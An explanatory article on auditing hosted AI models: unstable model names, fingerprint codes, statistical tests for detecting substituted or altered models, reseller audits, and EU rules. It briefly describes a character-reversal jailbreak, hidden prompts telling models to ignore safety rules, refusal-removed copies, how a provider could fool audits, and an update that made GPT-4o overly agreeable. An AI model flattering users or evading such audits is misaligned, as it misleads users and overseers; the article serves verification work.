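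OpenAI appears to be dropping dates from its model names too. Its API reference lists dated names for models up to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, but only undated names for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only one snapshot, the default gpt-6-astra, which suggests that the name refers to a fixed version. But the page has no explicit promise like Anthropic's, and GPT-5's undated name was an alias. An auditor who tests gpt-6-astra should record the date and keep a copy of the page.

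A provider can also announce an update to a model without changing its name. OpenAI announced in its release notes for 28 May 2026 that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API. Anyone reading a safety result for "GPT-5.5 Instant" now also needs the test date to tell which version was tested.

Some models are released without their developer's name. In August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared this way on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. Six days later, an official announcement identified it as GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, counted 20 such releases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026, and recommends reconstructing a model's launch specifications from archived web pages. Ox Alpha's page listed the maximum input and output as 1,048,576 tokens, but the figure for the named model was 1,310,720. A verifier who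 used only the later page would have had the wrong token limit for the anonymous version.

### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis use the term *referential stability* for the stable resolution that hosted models lack, and they define it formally. Let i be an identifier, such as a model name, and let c be the circumstances of a request, such as its time, region and user account. The resolution r gives the configuration that the request reaches, written r(i; c). If the name leads nowhere, r gives the symbol ⊥. Let C be the set of all circumstances in which somebody intends to rely on a safety claim. Then

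stable(r, i, C) holds if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C.

A claim is *bound* if its identifier is stable over C and leads to an actual configuration. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*, even if it is true of the system the evaluators tested.

Whether a claim is bound depends on how long people rely on it. Suppose every request for gpt-5-2025-08-07 during November 2026 reached one configuration. A claim about that snapshot would then be bound if it were meant for use only in November, but unbound if it were meant for use until the end of January 2027, because the name no longer reaches any model from 11 December. A safety report should therefore state the period it is meant to cover, and ideally the regions and account types as well.

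An identifier's reliability also depends on what keeps it fixed. Git, the software many programmers use to track their code, has several ways to name a version. A branch name moves to each new version by design. A tag normally stays on one version, but people can move it. A commit hash cannot move, because Git computes it from the content. Snapshot names for hosted models are most like tags, since they stay fixed only if the provider keeps its promise.

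### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

OpenAI also included a short code called system_fingerprint in some API responses. OpenAI described the code in its documentation as an identifier for the backend configuration that handled the request, and advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change. If each snapshot had kept one code until OpenAI changed something important, a verifier could have used the code to monitor the system.

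Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent identical requests in batches of 100, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed, a number meant to make the random draws repeatable. All requests came from one American account at a stable internet address. Any variation in the codes therefore came from OpenAI's side.

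| Name requested | Type | Different codes | Share of commonest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

If each code k accounts for a share p_k of the responses, two responses drawn at random from the two months have the same code with probability Σ p_k², which cannot exceed the largest share. Two random responses would therefore have different codes at least 81% of the time even for the steadiest model name, and at least 92% of the time for gpt-4.1. A developer who looked into every new code would be doing so almost constantly.

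The alias gpt-4o and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 codes, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name. A verifier with a large collection of codes could therefore have checked where an alias pointed, even though a single new code meant little.

Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the codes but did not compare the models' answers, so their study does not show that any model's weights or behaviour changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes represent, and a new software build or a different group of machines might produce a new code while the weights, prompts and filters stay the same. The 223 codes therefore do not necessarily correspond to 223 versions of GPT-4.1. The study does support the narrower conclusion that the codes cannot establish which system a safety claim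 refers to, even for a dated snapshot.

OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API does not include it. The company is also retiring the models in the study. The API reference listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the May 2024 GPT-4o snapshot, and OpenAI plans to shut down the other three snapshots on 14 January 2027.

### One model at several hosts

The host Replicate offers the strongest identifier that Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API. An evaluator can publish the hash with the results, and a later user can request that version. Replicate cannot reassign the hash to a new version, as it could with an alias, but a user who cannot inspect its machines still has to trust the company to run the version requested.

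Replicate does not disclose the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Together AI does, but it has no equivalent of Replicate's hashes. Both hosts scored three out of four on the extra questions, as did four of the other five hosts. A verifier can use a hash to detect that something changed, but not to identify what changed, and a precision label specifies only one of the important settings.

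A model may remain available from another host after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, but Bedrock listed it until August 2026. A verifier who has lost access to an evaluated model may therefore still find it on another host, but then has to check whether that host serves the same system.

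Anthropic's 2025 documentation states that snapshots of its models with the same date are identical on every platform and do not change. This commitment is useful but covers only the model. A host can still add its own filters, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on Azure.

The fact that an API still accepts an old model's name is also weak evidence that it still serves that model. The host Groq automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones, so a verifier who checks only the name could end up testing the replacement.

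### Terms of service that restrict testing

When the published documents are not enough, a verifier has to test the system, which the provider's terms may forbid. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products. These clauses could plausibly cover some benchmarking, but a university or regulator that builds no models has a much stronger case that its testing is allowed under them than under Cohere's wording. Together AI, one of the hosts, also explicitly prohibits benchmarking.

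Companies do enforce such clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its competing-product clause, and press reports said benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is limited evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent auditor. Still, an auditor whose work depends on one company's API has reason to get written permission first.

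Data-retention rules can also prevent a test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention requirement would have applied to its private questions. Testers keep questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them, and they lose some of that protection if the provider stores every prompt.

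Abraham and Bucknall propose rules on when providers must disclose changes, and a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Early notice could help the provider identify the tester's account.

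## Testing whether two sets of outputs come from the same model

When documents don't show which model a provider runs, a verifier can compare the provider's answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. For example, a customer might collect 250 answers from a company that hosts Meta's Llama, generate another 250 by running Llama's public weights on a rented machine, and test whether the same model could have produced both sets. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test that later researchers have used or tried to improve. The verifier doesn't need to read the answers or know which ones are correct.

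1. Choose a set of prompts, and fix the sampling settings and the maximum length of an answer.
2. Send each prompt several times to the reference copy and to the *endpoint*, the address at which the provider serves the model.
3. Compute a single number for the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Work out how often chance would produce a distance at least that large if both sets came from the same model. This frequency is the *p-value*, and the verifier reports a difference if it falls below a limit set in advance, such as 5%.

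### Measuring the distance

A model rarely writes the same 50-token answer twice, so counting identical answers is of little use with a few hundred samples. Gao and colleagues instead use a *kernel*, a function k that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. From the kernel they compute the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 E[k(y, v)]

Here y and y′ are two separate answers from the reference, v and v′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over answers and prompts. If the models are the same, all three averages are equal, so the MMD is zero. If each model's answers are more similar to one another than to the other model's, the MMD is positive.

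The kernel that worked best was also very simple. The *Hamming kernel* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the tokens at position i match and 0 when they don't. The sum runs to the maximum length, with padding at the end of shorter answers.

Suppose a verifier asks for three colours and collects three answers from each side, treating each word as one token.

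| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| red blue green | blue red green |
| red blue gold | blue red gold |
| red pink green | blue pink green |

The three pairs of reference answers match at 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The endpoint's three pairs have the same average. The nine pairs that combine a reference answer with an endpoint answer have six matches in all, an average of 2/3. The estimated MMD is therefore 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 2.

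To find out whether 2 is large, the verifier uses a *permutation test*. If one model wrote all six answers, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, and any other division into two groups of three was just as likely. There are ten possible divisions. The real one gives an MMD of 2, and none of the other nine gives more than 0.89, so the p-value is 1/10. With three answers a side, the p-value can't be lower than 10%, however different the models are. With four a side, there are 35 divisions, so the p-value can be as low as 2.9%. With hundreds of answers, there are too many divisions to list, so the verifier's software shuffles the labels at random several hundred times.

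The Hamming kernel cannot detect some differences between models because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, one model might output "heads heads" half the time and "tails tails" the other half, while another splits its outputs evenly between "heads tails" and "tails heads". Both output "heads" half the time in each position, so their MMD is zero and no number of samples will distinguish them, even though they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues also tried kernels without this defect, but those needed far more samples to detect the changes that providers are likely to make.

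### Simulations, and an audit from 2024

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power by altering models and checking how often the test detected the change. They altered the models by quantization or by *watermarking*, which adds a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-written. Each trial used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. For each prompt, they sampled an average of ten completions of at most 50 tokens from each of the original and altered models. They set the false alarm rate at 5%. The median power was 77.4%, but it varied greatly between models.

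| Model | Watermark | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 79% | 93% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 8% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 30% | 89% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 6% | 12% | 6% |

A host that reduced Gemma 2's weights to four bits without saying so would have passed this test about seven times in eight. A pass is much stronger evidence for Llama 3 70B. A verifier can find out how much a pass means for a particular model only by first running the test on an altered copy of it. The test was also poor at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but this matters less because hosts commonly serve models at 16 bits.

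Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, was easier to detect. After one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a little training on one subject had changed the model's wording on others. When Gao and colleagues swapped in an entirely different model, the test detected the swap every time unless both models were Llamas, in which case the detection rate could fall to about 75%.

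They then audited 31 endpoints run by nine companies, all serving versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. They collected the answers in July and August 2024, so the results don't show how the endpoints behave now. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar.

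The endpoints of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Together AI had told customers that it quantized its models, so some quantized models pass. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and the group released its code and about a million completions so that others could check the work.

### Ranking each answer among reference answers

Model equality testing sends the same prompt to the endpoint repeatedly, which few ordinary users do. A provider that notices the repetition can answer those requests with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt to the provider only once.

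The verifier collects one answer to a prompt from the endpoint and, in their experiments, 100 from a local copy of the genuine model. The local copy then scores all 101 for predictability. At each position it lists every possible token from most to least likely, and the place of the token that was used is its rank. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made of predictable words scores low. The verifier finds where the endpoint's score falls among the m reference scores:

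r = (number of reference scores below it + U × number of ties) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is another draw from the same source and is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the values of r should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. An endpoint whose model picks unlikely words too often will have too many values near 1.

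To measure unevenness, Zhu and colleagues sort the n values from smallest to largest and compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

With five prompts, the ideal values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which give ω² = 0.017. If the verifier gets 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² is 0.56. When the models are the same, ω² exceeds about 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the verifier would report a difference.

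Zhu and colleagues allowed each test 100 requests to the provider. Model equality testing sent ten prompts ten times each, while the rank-based test sent 100 different prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so its requests look like ordinary traffic. However, the rank-based test requires the verifier to generate 10,000 answers locally and to have the model's weights to score them, so nobody outside the company that made a closed model, such as GPT-6 or Claude, can use the test on it.

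To compare the tests, the researchers replaced a share of the endpoint's answers with those of an altered model, varied that share from none to all, and averaged the detection rate across the range. For 4-bit Gemma 2 9B, the average was 39% with the rank-based test and 21% with model equality testing. For 4-bit Mistral 7B, it was 59% and 50%. Both tests nearly always missed 8-bit versions of these models. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with average detection rates of 86% to 90% for the rank-based test and 75% to 82% for model equality testing.

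They also tried both tests on commercial hosts, repeating each test 500 times. The table shows how often each test found a difference. As a control, they ran the genuine models on a second type of graphics processor.

| Model and host | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B at Novita | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B at Hugging Face | 19% | 100% |
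| Gemma 2 9B at Nebius | 31% | 43% |
| Genuine models, second processor | 6–9% | 8–14% |

The two tests gave very different results for Mistral. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one position to the left and ruined the Hamming comparison. When the researchers put the space back, model equality testing reported a difference only 21% of the time. The result for Gemma at Nebius is harder to interpret. It passes because Zhu and colleagues count an endpoint as different only when a test rejects it more than half the time, but both tests rejected it several times as often as they rejected the control.

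The researchers did not try their test against a provider that knows how the test works. Such a provider could look for prompts on which the test is likely to detect its cheaper model, and send only those prompts to the genuine model.

### Audits of resellers

Many people buy access to closed models from *relays* or *gateways*, companies that forward requests to other companies' models. A verifier testing one of these services has no weights to run locally, so the developer's own API has to serve as the reference.

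In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *shadow APIs*, resellers that don't document where they send requests and often sell in countries the model's developer doesn't serve. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They bought access to eight models from three of the services, 24 endpoints in all, and tried to identify each model from its answers to diagnostic questions. Eleven of the 24 looked like a different model from the one advertised. One service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two services' GPT-5 resembled a small version of GLM-4.

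As a second check, they applied model equality testing to the same endpoints on up to four sets of questions. In their table of results, the test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, including 19 of 22 for one service and 7 of 22 for another. On endpoints they had built themselves, where they knew the true model, the test raised a false alarm 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions. At that rate, false alarms would explain only about three of the 40 differences.

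These substitutions can distort safety research. Under one attack, which hides a harmful request by reversing its characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API and about 0.67 through all three resellers. A researcher who tested Gemini through a reseller would have concluded that it was safer than it is. In other cases, the reseller's version was slightly more harmful than the official one.

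Lin, Wan and colleagues examined ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) and also reported silent substitutions, along with lost conversation history and billing errors. They identify a model mainly by how it reasons through structured problems. One of their supporting signals is a change in OpenAI's system_fingerprint code during a conversation. This is weak evidence because Ristea and Mavroudis saw dozens of codes for each fixed snapshot.

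In the most recent of these audits, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked each model 25 factual and reasoning questions, five times each, and compared the relay's accuracy with that of the official API. They chose questions that the genuine model answers reliably and cheaper models tend to miss. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price differed from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

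Wu and colleagues repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later. In the first round, Claude Opus 5 had answered 41% of the questions correctly through one cheap relay and 100% through the official API. The gap was still 58 points in the second round. But one relay's version of GPT-6 Astra went from 24 points below the official version to 3 points below, while another's went from slightly better to 25 points worse. In all, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model changed between pass and fail. Some of these changes may be noise. The researchers did not compare the official API with itself on the same schedule, and they treated five attempts at one question as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

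Audits like these have become very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) uses five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models favour different options when they choose "at random", and 50 answers to each prompt are usually enough to reveal the differences. In tests on 16 current models, the method distinguished the claimed model from the substitute in nearly all 240 possible pairings. An audit of one relay cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most a dollar to collect the reference answers. However, a relay can easily detect the audit because it sends the same five unusual prompts 50 times each.

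### Audits of hosted open models

The largest recent audit of hosts serving models with public weights is *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), which tested 96 OpenRouter endpoints serving 13 models, at a total cost of $7.20. Parikh asked 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a sound", four times each. Parikh looked for the closest match among 94 known models, and also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, using permutations to get a p-value, much as in model equality testing.

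Of the 96 endpoints, 92 were closest to the advertised model. Another, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was plainly serving a different model, since 90 of the 94 models matched its answers better than Maverick did. Google's Gemma 4 matched best, the answers identified the model as Gemma 4, and the host's bills showed Gemma 4's token counts. One of the remaining three endpoints behaved like the advertised model with its reasoning switched off, and Parikh could not explain the other two.

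The comparison between hosts flagged 22 endpoints, including those four. The other 18 were still closest to the claimed model, so they probably differed for some reason other than substitution. Reasoning settings were one source of variation. Of 15 hosts serving DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 let the model reason before almost every answer, 3 never did, and 1 did so on 38% of requests.

These figures don't show whether hosts have improved since 2024, because Parikh compared hosts with one another and Gao and colleagues compared them with the developer's weights. If most hosts of a model quantized it in the same way, Parikh's comparison would flag the few that had not. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports live measurements in which the quality of the same open model differed between hosts and drifted over time.

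### What a rejection or a pass establishes

*Ventor-QTest* (2026), another audit method, aims to test whether an endpoint behaves like a trusted reference "under a stated configuration". The configuration matters because a rejection shows only that the answers differed, which can happen for many reasons besides a change in the weights. Parikh cites a study, AgentProv, in which researchers kept the same model but added a hidden system prompt. Model equality testing then rejected the genuine model 67% of the time, and the rank-based test rejected it 53% of the time. These rejections correctly indicated that the served system had changed, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the host had substituted another model.

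Some changes of this kind are worth detecting even though the model is the same. For example, many models let the customer choose how much the model reasons before answering, and a relay can alter that setting. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test that sends the same problem to a relay twice in random order, once with the effort the customer paid for and once with a lower one. If the relay treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one, so the high-effort answer would be better seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. Six of the seven relays audited failed this test on at least one model. In 9 of the 20 failures the relay seemed to have reduced the effort, and in 11 it seemed to have raised it, which increases the bill when customers pay by the token.

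The reference outputs can also change. On four dates in October and November 2026, the same researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash at low effort through a channel that forwarded requests unaltered, and its accuracy ranged from 71% to 87%. A verifier who compared a relay's answers with official answers from the previous month might blame the relay for a change at Google, so both sets should come from the same day.

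A rejection also does not show how large or important the difference is, because with enough samples a good test will detect even a trivial one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that, according to Parikh, could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same model. The method found no difference between two separate runs of one small model at 16-bit precision, so false alarms do not explain that result. The verifier should therefore report the distance along with the p-value, although distance is only a rough guide to what users will notice. In the 2024 audit, distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in how far apart two endpoints scored on programming problems. The auditor has to decide separately, before testing, which differences a provider should be free to introduce.

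A pass applies only to the prompts in the sample. One of the resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models* sold a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that passed model equality testing on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The diagnostic questions also identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it scored about 37% on questions from the American medical licensing exam, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The equality test did detect a difference when Zhang and colleagues ran it on harmful requests, so a verifier's conclusion would have depended on which prompts they chose.

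An auditor who cares about one safety finding can build the test around it. The prompts can come from the safety evaluation, and the kernel can compare whether two answers are refusals rather than compare their wording. For each prompt, the MMD reduces to (p − q)², where p and q are the rates at which the two systems refuse. A missing space or a new writing style doesn't affect the result, provided the auditor's software still detects refusals.

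However, small changes in a rare behaviour take many answers to detect. Suppose the evaluated model refused 98% of dangerous requests, and the auditor collects 250 independent answers from each system. A standard test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect a fall to 90% about 97% of the time, but a fall to 96% only about a quarter of the time, even though that smaller fall doubles the number of dangerous requests the model answers.

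## Allowing legitimate changes without missing real ones

Many models can reason at length before they answer, and a company that serves one may switch the reasoning off to save money. The weights stay the same, but the answers change so much that a strict test will identify it as a different model. If the verifier loosens the test enough to allow this change, the test may also pass a copy with altered weights.

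Plant examiners handle a similar problem by judging plants only on listed characteristics, but AI auditors have no agreed list of changes that a provider may make freely.

### One reference configuration is not enough

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run a programmer's code. A coding agent's provider controls many settings that an ordinary API leaves to the customer. The researchers served Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, in nine configurations they considered legitimate: the default, a reasoning preset, two presets with reasoning off, two with added system prompts, two 8-bit versions, and one that added stored project notes to each request.

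They tried six existing methods on these honest services, and each raised false alarms in at least one configuration. Model equality testing and the rank-based test rejected every audit of a service with reasoning off. When the researchers compared their own evidence only with the default configuration, they also wrongly flagged 68.6% of honest audits. Comparing the same evidence with all nine configurations reduced that to 1.4%.

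Collecting more data increases false alarms, because a configuration change is a real difference that larger audits are more likely to detect. As the audits grew from one batch of tasks to four, the average false alarm rate against the default configuration rose from 24% to 37%.

Widening the tolerance doesn't help much either. Even when Lu and colleagues used hindsight to choose the smallest tolerance that would let all nine honest configurations pass, the test caught only 26% of substitutions on average. It caught none of three altered copies of Qwen3.5-27B: the official 4-bit version, a copy edited in a way that preserved its behaviour, and a copy with its tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. On a standardised scale, the typical distance from the default was 1.7 to 3.1 for these copies and 4.6 to 13.5 for three of the honest configurations, so no single cut-off can accept all the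 honest services and reject the copies.

### How CertClaim works

CertClaim makes the permitted configurations part of the provider's claim. The provider claims to serve Qwen3.5-27B in one of nine listed configurations, and the verifier rejects the claim only if the evidence rules out all nine.

The verifier first runs the genuine model on several batches of coding tasks in every listed configuration, then gives the suspect service new tasks of the same kind. Each batch contains three tasks, and the agent does each task twice under slightly different conditions. For one task, only one prompt tells the agent to check its work. For another, a test fails temporarily in one run. For the third, one run includes a test that contradicts the specification. The verifier scores how the agent moves between reading, editing and testing, how many calls it makes and how much it writes. If the weights are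 public, the verifier can also compute each token's probability under them.

The verifier also sends questions, called probes, outside the coding sessions. One set is a version of the rank-based test, and another uses questions that the genuine model reliably gets wrong.

For each configuration g, a permutation test turns the coding evidence into a single p-value, p_in, and each of the E sets of probes gives another. CertClaim combines them as

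p_g = min{1, (1 + E) × min(p_in, p_1, …, p_E)}

The factor 1 + E corrects for the fact that the smallest of several p-values is more likely to be low by chance than any one of them. The verifier rejects the claim if p_g is 0.05 or less for every configuration on the list. An honest provider uses one of those configurations, and p_g for that configuration will be 0.05 or less by chance at most 5% of the time. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however much the configurations differ.

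Suppose a host serves a 4-bit copy, the list has two configurations, and the verifier uses one set of probes.

| Permitted configuration | p-value from coding | p-value from probes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.30 |

A verifier that judged the two kinds of evidence separately would accept the copy, because the coding evidence fits the genuine model with reasoning on and the probes fit it with reasoning off. CertClaim requires a single configuration to fit both. Here p_g is 2 × 0.002 = 0.004 with reasoning on and 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 with reasoning off, so the verifier rejects the claim. When Lu and colleagues served the 4-bit Qwen copy in a permitted configuration, this rule detected it in every audit, while judging the evidence separately detected it in two thirds.

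### How well it performed

The researchers tested eight claimed models, three with public weights and five closed ones, in about 37,000 coding sessions. They summarise accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a substitute gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen audit of an honest service. If three honest audits score 1, 2 and 4 and two audits of substitutes score 3 and 5, the substitute has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

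CertClaim's average AUC was 0.992, and none of the six earlier methods averaged above 0.77. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms at its chosen threshold. The table shows the results at the 5% threshold for one series of tasks.

| Claimed model | Equality testing: false alarms | Equality testing: substitutes caught | CertClaim: false alarms | CertClaim: substitutes caught |
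|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | 40% | 1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 76% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Devstral | 14% | 58% | 2% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 100% | 2% | 100% |

The alarms from equality testing are false only if they are taken as evidence that the weights changed. Once the researchers calibrated the test against every permitted configuration, it could distinguish all the substitutes for the five closed models, but it still missed the Qwen copy without refusals. Other single tests failed on other models, and an auditor can't know beforehand which test will work.

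CertClaim's low false alarm rates were measured on small samples. For GPT-5.4, it raised no false alarms in 36 honest audits, but the true rate could still be nearly 10%. The mathematical guarantee is therefore a better reason than these results to expect few false alarms, as long as its assumptions hold.

Most of the missed substitutes were blends of Devstral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, with its predecessor. The researchers made them by averaging the two models' weights. Every method missed the blends in which the predecessor made up a quarter or less.

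### The list and the reference

The guarantee against false alarms covers only the configurations on the list. Lu and colleagues built their lists of six to nine entries from model cards and common practice, without asking the providers. They left a few harmless but unlisted changes, such as an unusual temperature, out of their results. The guarantee would not protect a provider who made such a change. The entries for Qwen3.5-27B mostly vary one setting at a time, but real providers combine them. Five settings with two options each make 32 combinations. The guarantee also assumes that the provider keeps one configuration throughout the audit, so a new system prompt halfway through could cause a false alarm.

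Adding more entries makes substitutes harder to catch. The researchers prove that no test with a guaranteed 5% false alarm rate can detect a substitute more often than

5% + d

Here d measures how much the substitute's audit results differ from those of the most similar permitted configuration. It is the largest gap between the two in the probability of any one outcome. If d is 10%, no test can catch the substitute more than 15% of the time. Adding a permitted configuration can reduce d but not increase it.

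Deciding which configurations to list as permitted is partly a matter of policy. The researchers counted the official 8-bit release of Qwen3.5-27B as permitted and the official 4-bit release as a substitute, although the same developer published both. A safety auditor should list only configurations that the evaluation covered. Otherwise, if the evaluators tested a model only with reasoning on, CertClaim can pass a service that runs it with reasoning off, even though nobody has measured its safety in that configuration.

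The method also needs a trusted source of genuine outputs, either the public weights or, for closed models, the developer's own API. But Lu and colleagues tested closed models through a commercial gateway, and they acknowledge that its labels don't prove which model it served. Their results for GPT and Claude therefore show only that CertClaim can distinguish between whatever models the gateway served under different names.

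An auditor can expose a dishonest reseller by comparing its outputs with those of the developer's current API, but this comparison cannot detect changes the developer has made since the evaluation. To detect those, the auditor needs a copy of the evaluated weights, or outputs recorded at the time of the evaluation in every listed configuration.

### Which changes should require a new evaluation

Providers will sometimes need to go beyond the list. For changes after release, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences.

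| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift past a threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computation budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

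The component trigger doesn't depend on any measurement, so it would have applied to Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 as soon as the company deployed it. The drop that Mercor measured might also have set off the capability trigger, depending on the threshold. The GPT-4o update that made the model too agreeable would have been harder to detect because it changed the weights, which are not among the listed components. Detection would have depended on whether the test prompts brought out flattery.

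The Qwen experiments show why the capability trigger needs its own safety prompts. In coding sessions, an honest service with reasoning turned off differed more from the default than the copy without refusals did. A drift limit based on coding alone could therefore flag the honest service and miss the copy that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Abraham and Bucknall don't settle where the thresholds should be, because that depends on which behaviours matter. Providers must also compare each update with the evaluated version, not with the previous update. Otherwise, many small updates could add up to a large change without any of them crossing a threshold.

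### What the law counts as a modification

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, whatever the original provider does to it afterwards. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as quantization and merging make it hard to tell one model from another. By this definition, GPT-4o remained the same model after the update that made it too agreeable.

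This definition determines who is responsible for the model, but it doesn't mean an old evaluation still applies. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout each model's life, taking more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines don't specify which updates require which tests.

A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Most fine-tuning falls below it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, interprets the threshold as applying only to these other companies, never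 to the original provider.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to safety. Somebody can make a model stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the computation that trained it. The Commission could make an exception to its one-third threshold for such a model, because it describes the threshold as indicative and its underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

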